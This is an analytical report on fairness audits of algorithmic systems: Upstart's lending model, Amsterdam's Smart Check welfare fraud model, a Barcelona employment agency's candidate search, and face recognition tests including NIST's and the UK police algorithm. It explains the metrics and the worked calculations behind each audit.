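Suppose three applicants have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being Black, and Upstart approves only the last two. The estimated approval rate for Black applicants is (0.5 + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 40%. The probabilities are guesses, with the weaknesses the ICO found in inferred data, but the method does not treat a 50% guess as a certainty. The monitor left out Native American and multiracial applicants because it considered the estimates for those groups too unreliable.

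The next step was to run applicants through Upstart's process. The model predicts how likely each person is to default or to repay early, and a pricing engine turns the prediction into an annual interest rate. Upstart rejects the applicant if that rate exceeds every eligible lender's maximum. The monitor gave everyone the same loan amount and term so that differences in their requests would not affect the comparison.

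For approvals, the monitor calculated impact ratios relative to white applicants, men or people under 62. It treated a ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter if the gap was also statistically significant, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. Relman Colfax argued that a stricter threshold makes sense for an automated lending model because it is easier to rebuild and retest than most hiring tests.

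To compare prices, it divided the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation of all the rates, and set the threshold at 0.30. If the standard deviation were 6 percentage points, one group's average rate could be 1.7 points higher without crossing the threshold.

The monitor did not adjust for credit scores or other measures of creditworthiness. Adjusting for them would hide any gap they caused, and another measure might predict repayment just as well with a smaller gap.

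In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than white applicants and men, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. Black, Hispanic and female borrowers paid somewhat higher prices, though all the differences were under the threshold. The approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 again in the third quarter of 2021 and in Upstart's own figures for early 2022. Because of the agreement, readers cannot tell how far below 0.90 it was.

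Some of Upstart's partners may have wider approval gaps than these. The monitor based its main calculation on a lender with the highest maximum interest rate, and noted that a lender with a lower maximum might reject more people and have a wider gap.

Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. When the monitorship ended, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI and* (2024), a joint press release, quoted Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of government affairs, welcoming confirmation that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities". That overstated the evidence, because the monitor had found price gaps, though it considered them small.

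### Testing the inputs for proxies

The monitor looked separately for close proxies, meaning inputs that help the model mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic. It trained simple models to predict each borrower's race, sex or age group from all of Upstart's inputs, and compared their predictions with random guesses based on each group's size. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

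| Characteristic predicted | Random guessing | Logistic regression on Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor judged the gains for race and sex too small to suggest proxies, and no single input stood out as a predictor of either. The inputs did predict age well, which is common in lending because so many of them measure lengths of time. To test whether they helped only by indicating age, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers. An input that was only a proxy for age should add little within a group of similar age. Removing the suspect inputs still made predictions worse, so they evidently carried other information about repayment. The monitor nevertheless advised Upstart to make some of them, such as the year of an applicant's latest degree,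 even less precise.

This test can miss proxies, because a machine-learning model can combine several harmless inputs into something that tracks race. The monitor, Relman Colfax, had no way to check for such combinations, so it did not rule out proxies.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

The monitor searched for alternative models because of the approval gap for Black applicants. Its software tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs and adjusted the settings that govern how the model learns. After each change, it retrained the model and measured its accuracy and the gaps between groups.

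Among other conditions, an alternative could not push another group's ratio below 0.90 or significantly worsen one already below it. Smaller losses for other groups were acceptable. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without a threshold, the slight loss for women could block the much larger gain for Black applicants.

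In its third report, Relman Colfax (2022) focused on two alternatives, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. It measured their accuracy with Upstart's own error score, whose formula is confidential. A higher score means less accurate predictions.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
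| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Prediction of default alone | About the same | Misses more defaulters, but wrongly flags fewer reliable borrowers |

Upstart would have earned more in fees under either alternative model, while its partners would have borne the expected loss. But the profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, which puts any model with different predictions at a disadvantage. They also leave out applicants Upstart rejected who would have repaid. When the monitor checked predictions against loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models had overestimated defaults.

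The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the model being analysed by the time the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart run the same search on future versions and adopt any alternative that met the conditions.

### How much accuracy should a lender give up?

Upstart rejected one part of that recommendation, the test for whether an alternative is accurate enough. The two sides agreed that accuracy scores are uncertain but disagreed about what to compare.

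To estimate the uncertainty in the current model's score, the monitor measured the model's error on five parts of the data in turn and found that the average had a standard error of 10 points. On similar new data, the average would be within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the model, so the monitor reasoned that an alternative no more than 10 points worse would probably serve the business equally well. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

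Upstart compares the two models directly. It runs both on the same parts of the data, subtracts one model's error from the other's on each part, and checks whether the difference could be due to chance. An invented example shows how the two methods can disagree.

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's error | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
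| Alternative's error | 484 | 495 | 505 | 515 | 526 | 505 |

The current model's average has a standard error of about 7 points. The alternative model is only 5 points worse, so it passes the monitor's test. It fails Upstart's test because it is worse on every part by nearly the same amount, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

Upstart's method is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, because a batch of loans that is hard to predict raises both models' errors, and subtracting one from the other cancels that effect. But as the monitor pointed out, a real difference can still be too small to matter. Upstart itself usually doesn't replace a model for an improvement of less than one point.

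To support its position, the monitor trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The experiment is suggestive at best, because the monitor had used data from the later period to decide which inputs to drop.

Relman Colfax's practical argument is stronger. Developers tune a model to do well on a chosen score, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it. In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) warned that a lender which requires a fairer model to be just as accurate will rarely if ever adopt one, and that its testing may become "window-dressing". Some other lenders tolerate a drop of up to 5% in their accuracy measures.

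Upstart replied that it differs from other lenders because it depends on money from banks and investors, who could take it elsewhere if loans performed worse than predicted. The expected 3.6% fall in partners' profits under Model 2 partly supports that argument, although the estimate is flawed.

The monitor's standard also has a weakness, because its margin depends partly on how many parts the data are divided into. With 15 parts instead of five, the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 5, although an error would cost the business the same amount. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, but Model 2 would have barely passed even with that margin.

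The law does not settle the matter. Under the official commentary on the lending rules, the test is whether a lender's need can "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. The monitor knew of no court decision on a comparable case and conceded that a court might side with Upstart. The parties asked regulators for guidance, but guidance has become less likely since federal agencies retreated from disparate-impact enforcement.

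Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every model update, uses the 0.90 threshold and checks its inputs for proxies. It also developed its own search method, in which a second model detects gaps between groups and helps train the first to reduce them. Upstart planned to use the method to reduce approval gaps only when a ratio fell below 0.80, citing its operating costs. The monitor did not verify Upstart's claim that the method works well.

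### The regulator's no-action letter

Upstart was already sending test results to a federal regulator before the monitor arrived. In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Upstart its first no-action letter, a promise not to take action against a company over a specified practice. In return, Upstart had to report regularly on its lending.

The CFPB published some of the results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* (2019). Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart had supplied these figures, and the CFPB said it had not replicated them. Upstart then advertised them with the words "According to the CFPB".

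The Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments* explains that the comparison was with a hypothetical model that used only traditional credit data. A lender can improve on such a model without narrowing the gap between groups. If the traditional model approves 40% of white and 30% of Black applicants, and the new one approves 48% and 36%, both approval rates rise by a fifth and the impact ratio stays at 0.75. Reg Report's *Bureau asserts use of ‘alternative data’ by one firm reaped benefits* (2019) quotes the CFPB as also reporting "no disparities that require further fair lending analysis". This doesn't necessarily contradict the monitor, who tested a later model and compared groups with each other.

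The CFPB (2020) issued the second letter the day before Upstart signed the monitoring agreement. The letter protected Upstart from CFPB discrimination cases over the model for three years. In return, Upstart had to test for adverse impact, research less discriminatory alternatives, give advance notice of significant changes, and give the CFPB access to the code that carried out these checks. The CFPB could therefore see much of what the monitor saw, but the full testing plan was confidential, and the public got a summary. The monitor published its methods, an unfavourable finding about Black applicants and the estimated cost of two alternatives.

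The letter ended early because Upstart wanted to change its model. In April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB it planned to add a significant number of new variables, and the CFPB asked for more time to review them. Upstart responded by asking for the letter to expire on 30 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). Upstart said it needed to keep its risk models up to date while the economy was changing quickly. The CFPB terminated the letter in June, and Upstart could then change the model without waiting for the CFPB's review. The monitor stayed until March 2024, but it could not delay an update either.

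## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: testing before and during a pilot

The city of Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud model on past applications, much as Upstart's monitor tested that lender's models on past applications and loans. The city corrected the bias it found, then ran the corrected model on new applicants in 2023. During this pilot, the groups the model wrongly flagged more often were different from those in the earlier test, and the city abandoned it.

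The model, called Smart Check, picked out welfare applications that the city should investigate. Caseworkers had done this by reading each application. Investigators can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

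Amsterdam also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Their main article also appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods. The city released its code and documents as soon as Lighthouse asked, but data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists instead sent tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals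 (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

The journalists therefore had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets, and some figures for the corrected model differed from the city's published ones by more than rounding could explain.

### The model and its training data

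The developers trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had been worth investigating. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. Its 15 inputs included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

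The labels were based on the judgment of city staff, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation, so they could be biased. The training data also had a far higher share of suspect cases than the model would be used on. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

### Which error to equalise

The city considered several measures of fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated them for the original model.

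| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

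The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last. Such conflicts are unavoidable when base rates differ, and these figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants in this dataset were labelled worth investigating.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations harm people and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to measure in live use, since staff need to check only the people the model flags. To measure the false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

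Even when two groups have equal false positive shares, innocent people in one group can be more likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000. If 800 people in the first group and 400 in the second have done nothing wrong, an innocent person's chance of being flagged is 12.5% in the first group and 25% in the second.

### Testing and reweighting the model

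In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

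The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

To correct the bias against migrants, the developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others when the model learned. They gave extra weight to Western applicants who had been worth investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the other two combinations. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out the standard formula, which gives weights in these directions:

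weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both that group and that label

In an invented dataset of 1,000 cases, 240 of 600 Western applicants and 260 of 400 non-Western applicants are labelled worth investigating. Half of all cases have this label, so if nationality made no difference, 300 Western and 200 non-Western applicants would have it. Each Western applicant with the label therefore gets a weight of 300 ÷ 240, or 1.25, and each non-Western applicant with the label gets 200 ÷ 260, or 0.77. For applicants without the label, the weights are 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.43 for non-Western applicants. After weighting, the label applies to half of each group, so nationality alone no longer predicts it.

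On the test data, this nearly eliminated the gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. Internal testing also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men remained. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and their disadvantage grew. The gap in false discovery rates also widened.

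Ionescu and colleagues simulated reweighting with accurate labels, varying the size of a group and how common the outcome was in it. Reweighting made the model miss more true cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its false negative rate rose by 6 percentage points. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

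Those simulations concern health care, where a missed case can leave a patient untreated. In fraud detection, a person the model misses avoids an investigation, and the burden shifts to people it wrongly flags in other groups. That shift may be fair if past investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants. Amsterdam could not determine whether they were from its labels, because the same investigators had supplied them.

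### Reviewers and the welfare recipients' council

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. City staff presented the plan in late 2021, but in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised them to stop.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using people's data without transparency or democratic control. The council also thought the intrusion was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers dropped age and some other inputs but continued the project.

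Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the reweighting in 2023. He argued that a model that treated migrants fairly overall might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

Before the pilot, the city published its favourable test results. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, a government list of public algorithms, the tool treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still includes these claims and none of the pilot's results.

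### The live pilot

According to the city, the pilot ran from April to August 2023. Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). Staff went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to send it for investigation. Applicants could opt out of the scoring, but none did.

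The pattern of wrongful flags was now close to the caseworkers' own.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| Original model, tested on past applications | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged | Men 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged |
| Reweighted model, tested on past applications | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equal | Bias against men remained |
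| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged |

A 22% gap may be weaker evidence than it sounds. If half the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, the model would have wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men. That difference gives a z of 1.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 13% of the time. The city considered its bias analysis inconclusive about whether the model had a discriminatory effect, according to openresearch.amsterdam.

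Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations, and that these were barely more or less likely to find a problem than investigations under the caseworkers' process. According to openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the commission that approved the project, also reports the city's view that the model selected cases more effectively.

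More flags with the same success rate would mean more false positives, so the two accounts can't both be right if their figures measure the same thing. The figures may come from different stages, before and after the checklist. According to Lighthouse, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there would be no simultaneous comparison between the two. But the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications alongside the model. Either way, the pilot provides no clear evidence that the model improved on caseworkers.

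### Why the results changed in live use

Lighthouse suggests that the model flagged too many applications because its 0.56 threshold was too low. This is a likely explanation, since suspect cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. Suppose a model catches 70% of applications worth investigating and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications are worth investigating, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 100 are, it flags 70 correctly and 270 wrongly. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold.

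The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse did not identify a cause. Reweighting balances the groups only in the training data, and the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants in ways that affected their scores. The correction may have been too strong, or the small number of flags may have exaggerated the gaps. The standard for a wrongful flag may also have shifted, since it depended on the judgment of the staff who checked the cases.

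### Stopping the project

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city council backed his decision in April 2024. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

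The testing arguably worked. The city set a condition, checked it on live cases, published the unwelcome results and withdrew the model after a few months. Without the pilot, it would have had only the reassuring results from tests on past applications. Rotterdam, by comparison, told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

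Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision to stop because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had also found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. The city said it stopped because it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt points out that nobody can ever do that, and argues that the city should have decided how much bias was acceptable.

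De Zwart thinks the city should not have built the system. In November 2023 he advised ending it because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also objected that a government should not use data on people's past to judge what they will do, an objection that would still apply if the bias figures improved. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the caseworkers' process was also discriminatory, but she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs and the burden of paperwork instead. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied.

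The two sides are comparing Smart Check with different things. A model with smaller and better-documented gaps between groups could be an improvement over biased caseworkers. But it might do more harm than a welfare office that investigates far fewer people, even if the model treated every group alike.

### Following candidates through a public employment agency

The published group figures for Smart Check cover whom the model wrongly flagged, but not how staff treated applicants afterwards. An August 2026 audit of a Spanish public employment agency covered much more of the process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers through a commercial search platform called TalentClue. The agency cooperated with the audit, and an EU research project funded it.

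The audit divided the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms and filters. TalentClue searches its database and returns a list of profiles. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews and chooses. Galdón-Clavell obtained about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

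Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists showed larger gaps.

| Vacancy or candidate group | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
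| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Women were also matched with vacancies that paid an average of €1,147 a year less than men's, and the gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched with vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. A test of TalentClue's search results alone would miss that drop, because it happened after the search.

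Comparing the records with the city's workforce also showed that people aged 55 and over, who were 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, were effectively absent from the data. They may not have registered, or searches may have excluded them, since TalentClue let analysts filter by age and sex. The agency or its supplier may also have removed their records before the audit. An auditor who calculated selection rates from the same data would find no age gap affecting older people, because there would be no older candidates to count.

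Galdón-Clavell overstates the contrast in arguing that a model-only audit would have passed the system on its equal hiring figures. Such an audit would examine TalentClue's output rather than employers' hires, and it could also break results down by salary or age. The hiring figures are also doubtful because the agency does not systematically collect outcomes after sending out a shortlist. Still, the actual audit shows how far an equal total can differ from the results at earlier stages.

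It could not establish what caused the gaps. The records did not include skills or work experience, gender was missing from 24% of them, and the data did not separate the effects of the search software from those of the analysts' choices. Some groups were also very small. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.51%, against 11.89% for men, but their rate was based on about ten shortlistings in only 285 records.

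The results also varied by year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would have narrowed the gap in percentage points even if the ratio had stayed the same. The ratio improved too, from roughly 0.7 to 0.9, though nobody had documented any retraining or deliberate correction. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. Her firm, Eticas, carries out such audits and could benefit from that advice, but the five-year change supports it.

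Amsterdam's own staff had built Smart Check, so the city could open its code to outsiders. Barcelona Activa could not do the same with TalentClue. The supplier did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matched and ranked candidates, or share the results of any fairness tests. Galdón-Clavell advises public bodies to buy only systems that can be audited, and to require access to documentation, test results and operating data before putting them into use. She also advises them to keep better records of their own work. Barcelona Activa had not recorded which keywords and filters its analysts used, so even full access to TalentClue's code would not have shown who had searched by age or sex.

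## Testing face recognition, from Gender Shades to UK police searches

Companies that sell face recognition software usually keep its workings as closed as TalentClue's, but anyone who can send it photographs can test it. In a benchmark test, the tester labels each image with the right answer and the person's group, then compares the system's errors across groups. The image set should be balanced, with each group making up a similar share.

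### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known test of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), an uninvited audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three products that classified faces in photographs as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese developer of Face++.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own image set because existing ones contained so few people with dark skin. In IJB-A, a widely used set, darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people. The new set contained photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker-skinned. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set.

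Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Product | Error rate for lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
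| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

An unbalanced image set would have hidden much of this. Microsoft's overall error rate in 2017 was 6.3%. If the test images had had IJB-A's mix of people, and the error rate for each group had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 2.2%.

The follow-up suggests that publicly naming companies pushed them to improve. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and their products may have been improving too. The three named companies also knew what sort of photographs the researchers used, so they could have improved their results on formal portraits of politicians without improving as much on other images.

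Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex uses different technology from recognising an individual. The distinction is correct, and it limits what Gender Shades can show about police use of face recognition.

### Classifying, verifying and searching

A gender classifier assigns a single face to a category, whereas face recognition compares faces. In one-to-one matching, the software compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, as when a passport gate checks a traveller against their passport photograph. In a database search, it compares one image, called the probe, with every image in a database and returns the most similar ones.

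Both kinds of recognition produce a similarity score for each pair of faces. The operator usually sets a match threshold, and the software reports only pairs that score above it. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

A search gives the software many more chances to be wrong than a single comparison does. Suppose it has a one in 10 million chance of wrongly matching any two strangers. If the comparisons are independent, a search of 180,000 faces will produce at least one false match about 1.8% of the time, and a search of 19 million faces about 85% of the time.

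For this reason, testers measure searches with their own version of the false positive rate:

False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches for people who are not in the database that return someone above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

The corresponding measure of success is the true positive identification rate, which is how often a search for someone in the database returns the right person.

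### NIST's tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested face recognition since 2000, but Gender Shades made differences between groups a public issue. People widely cited it as evidence about recognition software, which it had not tested. NIST noted this in its own study of demographic effects, which Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published in December 2019 as part 3 of the *Face Recognition Vendor Test*. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, including photographs from mugshots, visa applications and border crossings.

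In NIST's tests, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. The rates in one-to-one matching of photographs from immigration applications were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, though NIST did not test that explanation. False negative rates differed much less, usually by a factor below 3. Some search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, so large gaps are avoidable.

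NIST has continued the tests, and large gaps remain even in very accurate software. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face comparison software, cites a figure published by the Federation of American Scientists. The best system available in March 2025 produced false positives for West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. NIST uses these categories, so the figure probably comes from its tests. The errors could still be rare. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800. The ratio also compares two extreme groups, and most pairs of groups would have closer rates.

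Developers choose whether to submit software to NIST, and Amazon had not submitted any for the 2019 study. NIST's results also may not hold at the threshold and on the database that a buyer uses.

### The test of the UK police algorithm

British police can search about 19 million custody photographs, taken when officers detain people, through the Police National Database. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, forces run around 25,000 face searches a month, using stills from sources such as CCTV, phones and doorbell cameras. The Home Office commissioned a test of the search algorithm, which the company Cognitec makes, and published the results on 4 December 2025.

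The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, gives the full account in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory reused an image set collected in 2022 for a test of different software, described in *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023). The set contains 3,914 images of 401 volunteers, including 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people, recruited from actors' agencies and the police cadets. Each volunteer appears in about ten pictures, which include custody-style portraits, phone photographs and selfies.

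The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and the three ethnic groups. It added another picture of the volunteer to the database for 3,513 searches but not for the other 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so by that measure it was almost perfect for every group. The bias appeared in the searches for people who were not in the database.

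| Match threshold | True matches found, everyone | FPIR, everyone | White men | White women | Asian men | Asian women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
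| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 38.6% | 48.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 found hardly any more true matches, but it raised the overall FPIR from 2.7% to 32.6%. Whether it made the bias worse depends on the measure. The ratio of Black women's rate to white women's fell from about 99 to about 5, but the difference between the two rates grew from about 10 percentage points to 57. The difference is the better guide to harm because it determines how many extra searches of Black women produce a false match.

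The ratio of 99 is also very imprecise. The 0.1% rate for white women represents roughly one false match in about 800 searches. A second false match would have halved the ratio, and it would have been undefined if there had been none. The gap itself is well established. Based on the laboratory's standard error, the true rate for Black women at 0.80 is probably between 5% and 15%, far above the rate for white people of either sex.

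Searches for young people were also more likely to return a false match. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

The 0.90 threshold removed all the false positives in this test, but the rate of true matches still differed by race. The algorithm found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. A miss does no direct harm to the person police are looking for, though it may matter to victims and to the families of missing people.

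The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or of no consequence to the people affected. A difference of a given size is less likely to be statistically significant in a small test. At a setting of 0.85, roughly seven searches for Black women produced a false match and none for white people did, but the laboratory judged the variation statistically insignificant. With several thousand volunteers, it might well have reached a different conclusion about that setting.

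### Who gets wrongly matched

The people at risk from a false match are those whose photographs are in the database, because one of them may become a suspect. Someone who is falsely matched usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so the demographic make-up of those falsely matched depends both on the algorithm's errors and on whom the police search for.

The laboratory estimated the combined effect by assuming that police searches had the same demographic pattern as arrests. The arrest shares below come from the figures it used.

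| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top matches with no threshold | Share of false top matches at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

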